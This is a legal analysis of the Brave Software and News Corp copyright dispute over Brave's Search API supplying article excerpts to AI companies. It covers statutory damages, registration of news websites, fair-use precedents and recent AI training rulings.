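The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) governs the damages that Dow Jones and NYP Holdings sought, and § 503 covers the destruction of copies.

The injunction, a court order against further copying, would have covered the articles wherever Brave found them on the web. Brave had apparently stopped indexing News Corp's own websites in March 2025, so it could have replied that there was no copying left to forbid. News Corp's lawyers gave no example of an article Brave had copied after that month.

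They also asked the court to bar Brave from using any index or database that contained even excerpts of the articles, including other companies' databases. An injunction normally binds only the parties and people acting together with them, so the court probably could not have made a non-party such as Mistral delete stored text.

News Corp distinguished Brave's business products from its consumer search, but Brave uses the same search index for both. News Corp demanded the destruction of any index that Brave could not show to be free of the articles. Taken literally, this demand could have shut down Brave's public search engine because of two newspapers' pages in an index of billions.

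A judge would have been unlikely to go that far. Under the U.S. Code, a court "may" order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. According to the congressional report printed with that section, this wording lets judges avoid needless waste. The obvious solution would have been to delete the two newspapers' pages and keep the rest, although Brave might have struggled to prove that no copies remained on other websites it had indexed.

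### What the damages could have come to

A copyright owner can recover either its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings asked for all three. Lawyers often do this because the U.S. Code lets the owner delay the choice until just before the final judgment.

To claim Brave's profits, the publishers would have had to prove only its gross revenue. Brave would then have had to prove its costs and show how much of the profit came from something other than the articles. This rule would have put pressure on Brave to reveal its API revenue. But the API's profits came from an index of billions of pages, and the two newspapers' articles were a tiny part of it, so their share of the profits would have been difficult to measure. The publishers' actual losses, presumably unpaid licence fees and lost readers, would also have been difficult to measure.

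Statutory damages avoid these problems, and few other countries have them, according to Samuelson and Wheatland's *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law* (2009). For each work Brave had infringed, the judge or jury could have awarded any sum from $750 to $30,000. If the publishers proved wilful infringement, the maximum rose to $150,000. If Brave proved that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the minimum fell to $200, but Samuelson and Wheatland write that this "virtually never happens".

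The publishers asked for up to $150,000 "for each infringement", and Stempel reported the demand in those terms. But under US law, these damages are awarded per work, so Brave would have owed one award for an article however many times it had delivered the text. The publishers also could not have collected twice for the same article by winning on both the input claim and the output claim.

| Award per work | Total for 1,000 works | Works needed to reach $1 billion |
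|---|---|---|
| $200 (minimum for innocent infringement) | $200,000 | 5 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $750,000 | about 1.3 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $30 million | 33,334 |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $150 million | 6,667 |

Brave said in its 2025 complaint that it feared a claim for "potentially billions of dollars". A claim for $2 billion would have required 13,334 works, each at the highest rate of damages. Brave's estimate of how many registered works the News Corp companies owned doesn't show whether that was realistic, because it appears to include works owned by businesses such as the book publisher HarperCollins, which made no claim, and Brave had not necessarily copied everything the companies owned.

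The highest rate also required proof of wilfulness, which generally means that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The publishers could have cited Brave's anonymous crawler and the 2023 criticism that had alerted Brave to doubts about its right to sell the text. But News Corp's letter arrived only in February 2025, and Brave apparently stopped indexing News Corp's websites within weeks. The letter would therefore have been weak evidence that the earlier copying was wilful.

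Brave could also have argued that it honestly believed its use was fair. US law cancels statutory damages for certain people and institutions, such as nonprofit libraries and public broadcasters, if they reasonably believed their use was fair. Brave was a commercial company, so it could have used its belief only to contest wilfulness or to argue for a lower award. According to the congressional report printed with the U.S. Code, a court may consider evidence of actual losses and profits when setting statutory damages. If the publishers had lost little, an award near the maximum would have been hard to justify.

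### Which works would have counted

A copyright owner can claim statutory damages only for works it registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Samuelson and Wheatland give the deadline as three months from publication. Registration before the infringement begins also qualifies, but this does little to help newspapers because a crawler may copy an article within hours. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, said owners who miss the deadline also lose the right to claim lawyers' fees.

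For years, this was a serious obstacle for news websites, which change all day. Newspapers could register their printed issues in groups, but websites had no equivalent until July 2024, when the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) allowed a publisher to register a month of updates with one application and a $95 fee. By then, Brave had been selling the Search API for 14 months. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings would have needed to use some other route to register anything that had appeared only online before July 2024.

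The 2024 rule covered only websites with news on all subjects. Barron's, which specialises in investing, might not have qualified, although the Copyright Office had separate group registration options for other periodicals. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) amended its definition of a news website in August of that year, too late to help with anything Brave had copied before March 2025.

Registration does not settle what counts as one work. Under the U.S. Code, all the parts of a compilation count as one work when a court calculates statutory damages, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. If Brave copied 50 articles from one issue of the Post, NYP Holdings might have been entitled to 50 awards or to one.

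The way publishers register copyright could have helped Brave. The Copyright Office's help page, *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website*, requires the claim in each update to be "limited to the collective work". The 2024 rule extends the registration to individual articles that the publisher fully owns, but the office doesn't check ownership, so the publisher must prove it in a dispute. For example, a registration by NYP Holdings would not cover a news agency's story that the Post had only licensed.

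Dow Jones faced this argument when it sued Harris, a professor at a public university who had distributed its articles in a newsletter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, Harris argued that Dow Jones had exaggerated its damages by counting individual articles when it had registered entire newspaper and magazine issues. He also objected that Dow Jones had not alleged any registration for hundreds of the articles.

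Publishers can counter with an argument from the Copyright Alliance, a group representing copyright owners. Its *Comments NPRM Group Reg. of Updates to News Websites* (2024) argued that an article should earn its own award if the publisher owns it and it has "independent economic value". This argument is stronger for online articles than for those in a printed newspaper, because each online article has its own web address, people can find and read it without seeing the rest of the issue, and Brave's API returned text from individual articles.

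The federal appeals courts have taken different approaches. In *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, allowed only one award for an album, even if each song had its own copyright. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court distinguished earlier cases in which the owner had issued the works separately and the infringer had combined them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a finding that photographs from an owner's database were not a single compilation, according to IP Update's *Statutory Damages*, so each photograph could qualify for its own award. Brave had probably exposed itself to the less favourable approach by suing in California, its home state.

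By a rough calculation, the answer to this question could have changed the maximum by hundreds of millions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal normally prints six issues a week and the Post seven, so together they published about 1,200 issues between the launch of the Search API in May 2023 and March 2025. If each issue counted as one work, the maximum for that period would have been about $180 million, and older articles that Brave had copied would have added to it. If each article counted separately, six registered articles from every issue would have taken the maximum past $1 billion.

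## How did Brave defend itself?

Brave argued that it ran a search engine. Search engines have to copy web pages to work, courts had accepted this for decades, and in Brave's view selling the results for use in a chatbot did not change that. Brave also argued that a ruling for News Corp would strengthen Google and Microsoft, that News Corp was abusing its copyrights by demanding payment, and that the terms of service on News Corp's websites did not bind Brave.

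Brave set out this defence at length in its first complaint, in March 2025. Its second complaint, in May 2026, seems to have followed the same plan, since News Corp's answer responds to it under headings such as fair use, breach of contract and copyright misuse. The wording below comes from the first complaint, except where News Corp or the press quoted the second. Brave wrote both complaints before seeing the counterclaims, so it was replying to News Corp's letter of February 2025, in which News Corp objected to more than it later sued over.

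### Is a chatbot just another searcher?

Brave said that a chatbot's use of its search engine was "legally no different" from a person's. A search engine has to copy pages before anyone asks a question, and it has to show some of their text so that the searcher can judge the results. Brave also called selling API access a traditional way for search engines to make money.

Brave pointed out that Google and Microsoft use their own search data to support their chatbots, Gemini and Copilot. This comparison is probably the best part of Brave's case. If giving article text to a language model is unlawful when Brave does it for a customer, a court would need a reason to allow it when one company owns both the index and the model. News Corp's emphasis on resale doesn't fully justify treating them differently, because Google could buy a licence too.

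Brave also cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress gave search engines a "safe harbor" from some copyright claims. The safe harbor covers search engines that link to infringing material on someone else's website, and was not written for companies that sell excerpts from their own copies. Brave used it only as evidence that Congress valued search engines, and none of the three declarations Brave requested relied on it.

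News Corp first replied publicly that "Brave harms content creators", as Stempel (2025) reported in *News Corp Sued by Brave Software, A Google Search Engine Rival*. Its lawyers gave a more precise reply in July 2026. News Corp accepted ordinary search and admitted that brief snippets can send readers to publishers, but it objected to Brave acting as an "unlicensed middleman" that sold the text itself to companies that could have bought it from the publishers.

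Brave's analogy is weakest for the disputed text, because the extra-alternate snippets could give a chatbot more of each page than the person it supposedly stood in for would get. Brave also stressed that it always named and linked its sources, but it sent those links to a customer's software, and the customer decided whether readers saw them.

News Corp was not very clear either about what it objected to. Its lawyers acknowledged that Brave's cheaper plan, Data for Search, sold traditional snippets, which they said they accepted. Yet their first claim covered all copying for Brave's business API products, which, read literally, includes that plan. A small search engine that buys ordinary results from Brave to show its own users could have lost its supplier. If Brave had pressed this point, News Corp would have had to say whether it objected to the length of the excerpts, to the AI customers,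 or to any sale at all.

### The competition argument

Brave told the court that News Corp's reading of the law would leave web search to Google and Microsoft. It cited an August 2024 ruling in a separate case, in which Judge Amit Mehta held that Google was an illegal monopolist and found that apparent rivals such as DuckDuckGo and Yahoo get their results from Microsoft's Bing. A company that needed a licence from every website before indexing it would probably never start a search engine.

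The same reasoning applied to chatbots. A small AI company without its own index has to buy current information from someone, and the owners of the two largest indexes sell competing chatbots. Brave cited a 2023 report that Microsoft had ordered rival chatbot makers to stop using Bing's data. The worry about losing access became more realistic when Microsoft closed its public search API in August 2025, five months after Brave first sued. In the second complaint, according to Stempel (2026), Brave accused News Corp of threatening generative AI, which many people considered "the most important innovation so far this century".

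News Corp denied that its approach would disrupt the AI industry. It said it had never refused to license its articles, "even to Brave", and that AI companies could pay for them. Brave had presented itself as an inventor with more than ten years of research and development, but News Corp replied that Brave "did not build its search engine from scratch" and had bought Tailcat in 2021. Brave's ten years probably include work Tailcat's engineers did before the purchase.

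Licences would not solve the problem as fully as News Corp implied, because the large AI companies Brave was worried about would find it easiest to pay for them. A large company can negotiate with hundreds of publishers and pay them all, while a small one may be unable to afford the lawyers, let alone the fees.

Eleven months after it apparently dropped News Corp's websites, Brave was reporting "exponential growth" in its API, which suggests that the product could survive without News Corp. Brave was really arguing about the possibility of losing every publisher, which might have ruined the product. Other newspapers could have made the same demands if News Corp had won.

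Copyright law also has no exemption for companies with larger rivals. Brave could use the public's interest in competition to support its fair-use and misuse arguments, but could not win on that interest alone.

Brave also noted that News Corp was a partner of Google's, which Tani described as an argument that News Corp was bullying Brave on behalf of larger technology companies. That would be an odd role for News Corp because Rupert Murdoch, as Tani recalled, has accused Google of stealing his companies' content and has at times argued for breaking it up. News Corp also had an obvious motive of its own, since it wanted to be paid.

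### Copyright misuse

Copyright misuse is a defence that American judges borrowed from patent law. An owner who has misused a copyright keeps it but can't enforce it until the misuse has ended and its effects have worn off.

The leading case on copyright misuse is *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in 1990. Lasercomb licensed its software on terms that barred customers from developing competing programs for 99 years. The defendants had plainly copied the software and had never agreed to those terms, but the court still refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright against them. The doctrine was attractive to Brave because it could have defeated the claim even if Brave had lost on fair use.

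Defendants often plead copyright misuse but seldom win. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind California's federal courts, accepted the defence in *Practice Management v. American Medical Association* (1997). The association had licensed its medical billing codes to a government agency on condition that the agency use no competing codes. The court rejected a misuse defence in *Apple v. Psystar* (2011) and noted that it had applied the doctrine sparingly. When the defence has succeeded, the copyright owner had usually tried to keep its licensees away from competitors. News Corp had no licence with Brave and had imposed no such restriction.

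Brave alleged two kinds of copyright misuse. The first was that News Corp was using the threat of enormous damages to extract payment for fair use. But this adds little to Brave's fair-use argument. If the use was fair, Brave would have won anyway, and if it wasn't, News Corp was entitled to ask for money. A court that treated a mistaken demand for payment as misuse would also have to find misuse in many failed copyright claims.

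Brave's other, more promising allegation was that News Corp wanted payment for its content "generally", including facts and other material that nobody can own. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), the Seventh Circuit suggested that a copyright owner might commit misuse by using its copyright in a database program to block access to public tax data stored in it. Brave had some basis for a similar argument in News Corp's terms of service, which it said restricted the use of everything on News Corp's websites. The letter was less helpful to Brave. Brave complained that News Corp had not distinguished protected from unprotected material, but in the passage Brave quoted, News Corp asked to be paid for the use and sale of its "copyrighted content".

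News Corp's answer denied each misuse allegation without arguing against it, as answers to complaints usually do. Its counterclaims made the allegations harder to sustain, because Dow Jones and NYP Holdings sued only over registered copyrights in two newspapers.

### Could the websites' terms of service bind Brave?

Brave argued that copyright law overrode the terms of service under preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or overlapping state law. Contracts are governed by state law. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state-law claim fails if it concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. Brave argued that News Corp's contract claim was in substance a complaint that Brave had copied and sold News Corp's articles.

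Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software licence against a man who had bought telephone listings on CD-ROM and put them online. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who accept it. The Second Circuit took a view closer to Brave's in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of breaking its terms by copying lyrics into search results, and the court held that copyright law preempted the claim. That ruling would have helped Brave most in New York, but Brave had deliberately avoided the court there.

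Brave also said it had never agreed to the terms. In a "browse-wrap" agreement, a website posts its terms behind a link and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to such terms because he had not known of them and the website had not done enough to draw his attention to them, even though the link appeared on every page. For the period before the letter, Brave's position looks at least as good as the customer's, since no person at Brave would normally see the pages its crawler visited. But a judge might expect a search company to know that newspapers post terms. After 27 February 2025, Brave certainly knew what these particular terms said, so any further crawling was riskier.

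A "click-wrap" agreement requires the visitor to press a button, and courts usually enforce it. A crawler that never creates an account or logs in would probably never press one. Brave also objected that all these terms were "contracts of adhesion", standard terms that one side can't negotiate. This objection is weak by itself, because most consumer contracts fit that description and courts routinely enforce them.

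Dow Jones and NYP Holdings never tested any of this, since they brought no contract claim. They may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble, because they would generally have had to prove their losses from a breach. Under copyright law, they could seek statutory damages and avoid a dispute over preemption.

### Did Brave index articles behind paywalls?

The search and contract arguments both depend on the claim that Brave took only what the publishers had left open. Brave made this claim twice in its first complaint. In one paragraph it said it never accessed or indexed content that a publisher "places behind a paywall". In a later paragraph the wording was "places only behind a paywall".

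The second version is less restrictive, because under it Brave could index a Wall Street Journal article that was closed to non-subscribers on wsj.com if another website carried the text openly. The first version can't be quite right as written, because Brave also promised never to "access" content on pages with a noindex tag, and its crawler can't detect that tag without downloading the page.

The evidence on paywalls is thin. The short excerpts from The Wall Street Journal and Barron's don't settle the matter because News Corp did not say how much of those pages was outside the paywall. News Corp also seems to have avoided contradicting Brave directly. It said it lacked the information to admit or deny what was probably the same statement in the second complaint.

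Longer excerpts would not necessarily prove that Brave had bypassed access restrictions. Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) explains that many publishers let search crawlers read articles that are closed to ordinary readers, so that they appear in search results. It also says, without evidence, that Brave gets access the same way Google does. This is doubtful, because Google lets websites check whether a visitor is Googlebot, and a careful publisher would open the article only after that check.

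A simpler possible explanation is that some websites send the whole article to every visitor and then cover it with a subscription notice. A crawler that saves the page's code would collect the full text without a password, and Brave could say, with some justification, that the publisher had sent it to everyone. The publisher would reply that the notice made its wishes clear. Rijo reported that the New York Times and three other newspapers have since alleged that Brave's AI answers reproduce paywalled articles, so the question remains open after the end of the News Corp case. A court would need the address from which Brave copied each article and a record of what that page showed to a visitor without a subscription to settle it.

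### Why Brave sued first

Federal courts generally let the first of two overlapping cases go ahead, so Brave had a good chance of keeping the dispute in California by suing first. The federal appeals court there, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled in 2003 and 2007 that image search engines made fair use of the pictures they copied.

Judges can disregard the first-to-file rule when a party sued only to be first. Brave could be accused of this because it sued before the deadline in News Corp's letter had passed. Reuters' *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival* (2025) described the suit as an attempt to "forestall" one by News Corp. But News Corp never filed a competing case in New York. In its 2026 answer, it admitted that Dow Jones had an office in San Francisco and that some of the relevant events had happened in the district.

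News Corp objected to the timing, calling the second complaint "premature", but gave no reason. It may have meant that Brave had sued while a deal still seemed possible, but in the same document it admitted that the dispute was unresolved and asked for damages. Brave had a fair reason to sue in 2025 rather than wait, since a copyright owner generally has three years to sue.

Suing first also let Brave describe the dispute before News Corp did. Brave's first complaint discusses search engines, privacy and bullying for nine paragraphs before it mentions generative AI. Brave also said that News Corp was attacking its "core, traditional search engine product". Early coverage repeated this description, with Bloomberg Law reporting in May 2026 that the case was about "basic search functions". Two months later, however, Stempel began his report on the counterclaims with News Corp's phrase "flagrant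 theft".

Brave's complaint put it at a disadvantage because News Corp could read Brave's defence before deciding what to accuse it of. By July 2026 News Corp had stopped objecting to ordinary search and was calling Brave's version of the case a "strawman". Brave's complaint was then mostly defending things News Corp said it accepted.

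## Would fair use have protected Brave?

Fair use would probably have protected Brave's copying to build its search index, but probably not its sale of long excerpts to AI companies, at least where the excerpts gave a customer much of an article. Both conclusions are uncertain because no decision binding on Judge Tigar concerned a service like the Search API.

Brave would have had to prove fair use even though it had started the lawsuit. The Andy Warhol Foundation had also sued first to seek a declaration, in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, and the Supreme Court still expected it to establish the defence. A jury could have settled disputed facts, such as how long the snippets were, but under *Google v. Oracle* (2021) a judge makes the final decision on fair use. The judge weighs the four factors together rather than just counting how many favour each side.

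A federal judge in California must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit. Decisions from anywhere else can only persuade.

| Decision | Court | Binding in California? | What the defendant copied | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985) | Supreme Court | Yes | Passages from an unpublished memoir, for a magazine | No |
| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Photographs, for image search | Likely yes |
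| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) | New York trial court | No | News articles, for a paid monitoring service | No |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Second Circuit | No | Books, for a search engine | Yes |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Second Circuit | No | Television broadcasts, for a paid monitoring service | No |
| *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Photographs of homes, for a searchable design website | No |
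| *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) | Supreme Court | Yes | A photograph, as the basis of a magazine picture | No |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | California trial court | No | Books, to train a language model | Yes for training, no for a pirated library |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | California trial court | No | Books, to train a language model | Yes, on the evidence presented |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | Third Circuit | No | Summaries of legal points, to train a legal search tool | No |

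### The purpose of the copying

A judge first asks whether the use was "transformative", meaning that it had a new purpose or character. For years, defendants who could show this usually won.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Warhol* made fair use harder to establish. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made more pictures from it than the licence covered, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one to the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, for $10,000. The Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and Warhol's picture, though they looked different, were both used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. A commercial copier that uses a work for much the same purpose as the original needs a good reason for copying that particular work.

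The Court ruled only on the 2016 licence, not on Warhol's other uses of the photograph, such as showing the pictures in a museum. Judge Tigar would therefore have had reason to consider Brave's index and its sales of text separately, as News Corp had done in its two claims.

#### Copying into the index

*Perfect 10* was Brave's best precedent here, because it was binding and concerned a search engine. Perfect 10 sold nude photographs to subscribers. Other websites posted the pictures without permission, and Google copied them from those sites and showed small versions in its image search. The Ninth Circuit found the use highly transformative because Google's small copies directed people to the pictures, which had been made as entertainment.

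*Authors Guild v. Google* went further, because Google had scanned more than 20 million books in full. Anyone could search the text and see a few short snippets showing how a book used the term. The Second Circuit held that Google had made the complete copies to give people information about the books, such as which ones mentioned a certain phrase, and that the snippets helped readers decide whether a book was relevant.

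In its 2025 complaint, Brave made the same point, saying it used the articles "to operate a search engine, which none of Defendants do." News Corp nearly conceded this by accepting ordinary search. It could still argue that the index also existed to supply the API, and that Brave couldn't justify copying for one product by pointing to another. But Brave needed the same copy for its public search engine, so this argument would have been stronger if Brave had kept a separate database for AI customers.

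The Ninth Circuit warned in *VHT v. Zillow* that calling a service a search engine doesn't automatically make its copying fair. Zillow, a property website, had let visitors search photographs of homes for decorating ideas, but the search covered only its own collection and didn't lead visitors to the photographs' original source. Brave crawls the open web and returns links, so the comparison would have helped Brave on this point.

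News Corp could also have pointed to Brave's anonymous crawler. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada trial judge allowed Google to keep copies of web pages, partly because owners could easily opt out with a tag. A publisher could not opt out of Brave without also leaving Google. This weakens Brave's claim to have behaved like any other search engine, but perhaps not by much, because the Supreme Court doubted in *Google v. Oracle* whether a copier's bad faith matters to fair use at all.

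#### Selling text to AI companies

For the excerpts, News Corp could turn to two decisions against companies that had also called their products search tools.

Meltwater crawled news websites for words its clients had chosen, such as a company's name, and sent the clients a report with the headline, a link, and two short excerpts from each matching article. The trial judge in New York found that Meltwater was selling a news-clipping service. Its clients paid for the journalists' text and seldom clicked through to the articles, so the excerpts didn't serve mainly to direct readers there.

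TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and charged clients $500 a month to search the recordings and watch clips of up to ten minutes. On appeal, Fox challenged the clips but not the search function. The Second Circuit called the clips somewhat transformative because they let clients find relevant material efficiently in a huge amount of broadcasting. But it ruled against TVEyes because the company gave clients nearly all the Fox content they wanted without paying Fox.

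News Corp described Brave in similar terms, saying it "does not enhance, analyze or reimagine the content it steals". This understates what Brave does, since finding the right passage among billions of pages is useful work. But TVEyes did similar work, and that wasn't enough to establish fair use.

Brave could answer that people read Meltwater's excerpts, but only a program reads Brave's, taking facts from the text and writing its own sentences. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and the Ninth Circuit has allowed copying done to reach unprotected material. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the video game maker Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court held that this intermediate copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to find out.

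This is probably Brave's best argument about the excerpts, and it distinguishes Brave from the companies that lost in New York. But it helps the chatbot's owner more than Brave. Accolade used its copies of Sega's code internally, whereas Brave sold the newspapers' sentences to others. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit held that a copy shop selling course readings could not rely on its student customers' educational purpose. Newspaper readers also mostly want the facts, and publishers still charge them for access.

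### The nature of the articles and the amount taken

The nature of the work slightly favoured Brave. Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction, and more from published works than from unpublished ones. News Corp stressed its journalists' craft, but a report of a bridge closure is still mostly facts. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit observed that this factor seldom decides a case, and added that the factual nature of news reports doesn't allow others to copy and redistribute them freely.

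The amount taken mattered more. Brave could admit to copying whole pages for its index, because the courts in *Perfect 10* and *Authors Guild* accepted complete copies where a search engine needed them. In *Authors Guild*, the court focused on how much text Google let the public see. Each snippet was about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, and it showed no snippets from works such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. Researchers working for the plaintiffs spent weeks running searches and recovered at most 16% of any book.

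Brave described no comparable restrictions beyond the length of a snippet and the limit of five per page, and a customer could get more by asking another question. Brave told the court that its search results never provided the full content of any third-party work, but News Corp's example of a nearly complete Post article seems to contradict that.

The comparison with Meltwater also counts against Brave. Meltwater's excerpts contained up to 300 characters from the opening of an article and about 140 around the client's keyword. That was between 4.5% and 61% of each of the 33 articles in the case, depending on the article's length. By Brave's own account, a chatbot could get five excerpts of 300 characters, more than three times as much text. The court could therefore have found that Brave delivered more text than Meltwater, which lost its case, without accepting News Corp's higher figures.

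Copying only a small percentage of a work does not guarantee a favourable result either. In *Harper & Row*, The Nation magazine copied about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's memoir of about 200,000 words. The Supreme Court still ruled against the magazine, partly because it had taken the passages readers most wanted, on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. A newspaper puts its most important information at the top of a story, so an excerpt from there may be worth more than its length suggests. However, Ford's memoir was unpublished and The Nation had deliberately beaten its official release, whereas Brave copied articles after publication.

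### The effect on readers

The final factor is the effect on the market for the original. Courts also consider what would happen if others copied in the same way, so Brave couldn't have won just by pointing to its small share of the search market.

The index alone takes no readers from a newspaper, because nobody can read it. But the newspaper may lose readers when a chatbot uses an excerpt to answer people who would otherwise have opened the article. Brave said its links brought readers to News Corp's websites, but they could do so only if chatbots displayed them. Meltwater made the same argument about its own links, yet its clients followed fewer than one in a thousand of its links to the Associated Press articles in the case.

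Some lost visits don't count as harm to copyright, however. In *Authors Guild*, the Second Circuit imagined a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet supplies the year, so the student never buys or borrows the book. The court saw no harm to copyright, because the author doesn't own the date. Many questions people ask chatbots about the news are like this. If an excerpt supplied only the fact that a bridge would reopen on Monday, the Post could lose a visitor without any harm to its copyright.

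The same reasoning works less well for an analysis or a long feature, which people read for more than one fact. A useful test would have compared visits to articles that Brave supplied with visits to similar articles that it didn't, but neither side published such figures. Their absence would have hurt Brave more at trial, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020) that the defendant must produce evidence about the relevant markets as part of proving fair use.

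News Corp put more weight on another kind of loss, the fees that AI companies would have paid for the articles. A judge's treatment of these fees would have depended partly on the first rulings about AI.

### What the AI rulings decided

#### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a court's decision. A startup, Ross, wanted to build a competing service that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judges' opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages marked as good or bad answers. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

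In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use. Jenner & Block, the law firm that later represented News Corp against Brave, wrote in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* that this was the first time an American court had decided fair use for AI training data.

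The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to their owner's, to compete directly with it. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross. The court described the use as "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

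Ross's service, like Brave's, searched a large collection and returned passages that answered a question. But the passages came from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and users never saw a headnote. Brave sold the protected text itself, which made its position worse in that respect. Its better argument was that it didn't publish a newspaper. By contrast, Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reported that Ross's lawyers had conceded at the appeal hearing that "at some level" its product and Thomson Reuters's were the same to a user. Nobody would use Brave's API in place of a Wall Street Journal subscription, although someone might use a chatbot that draws on it.

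The decision's reach is disputed. The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants in pending AI cases to use its reasoning almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use.

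Only months earlier, in *ASTM v. UpCodes* (April 2026), the same court held that a website had probably made fair use of private technical standards when it copied them word for word. Governments had written those standards into building codes. Sterne Kessler explained that the website served a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and that the standards' owner had failed to prove it was losing its market. Brave could cite the decision to show that verbatim copying can be fair use, but the comparison is limited because news articles, unlike those standards, are not part of the law.

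#### Bartz and Kadrey

Two judges in Brave's district ruled on fair use and language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered three uses separately, as IP Update explained. He held that training the Claude models on books was fair, comparing it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies.

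Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement ended the dispute before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's view of training.

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. Like Alsup, he considered training transformative, but he thought Alsup had overlooked the harm a model could do by flooding the market with competing books. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Courts Issue First Key Rulings on Fair Use Defense* quotes him as saying that Alsup "blew off the most important factor". The thirteen authors who sued lost because they had hardly argued market harm and had offered no evidence of it. The decision covered only those authors and left open a separate claim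 that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

The two theories of harm that the authors did pursue resemble News Corp's. The first was that Meta's model could reproduce their books, which Chhabria rejected because even tests designed to extract the text had recovered no more than about 50 words of any book. News Corp's three measured excerpts from Brave's API were two to four times as long. He rejected the authors' other theory, that they had lost licence fees, as circular.

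Alsup's method in *Bartz* of judging each use separately would have helped Brave argue that its index should be judged apart from its sales. Brave also says the pages it copied were open to everyone, so *Bartz* gave News Corp no easy argument about piracy. Alsup's findings on training would have helped Brave less, because it didn't train a model on the articles for the Search API and the text it sold wasn't new writing.

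#### The pending OpenAI decision

The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, including claims by newspapers. The defendants have asked him to rule without a trial that their use was fair. Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief opposing them, arguing that *Warhol* undermined many of the older decisions OpenAI relied on, and that *Authors Guild* and the image-search cases differed from AI training. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that defends training as fair use, called the litigation "the latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the question. Stein's decision would not bind a California judge either, but other judges would probably read it closely.

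### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

News Corp pointed to its agreements with OpenAI and Meta as proof that a market for licences existed. If Brave supplied the text for a fraction of a cent, a customer had less reason to pay the publisher.

The objection to counting unpaid licensing fees as harm is that it assumes what News Corp had to prove, that Brave needed permission. If the use was fair, Brave owed no fee and News Corp lost no fee. Otherwise, any copyright owner could defeat fair use by naming a price and complaining that the defendant hadn't paid it. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court repeated a legal treatise's warning about this circular reasoning.

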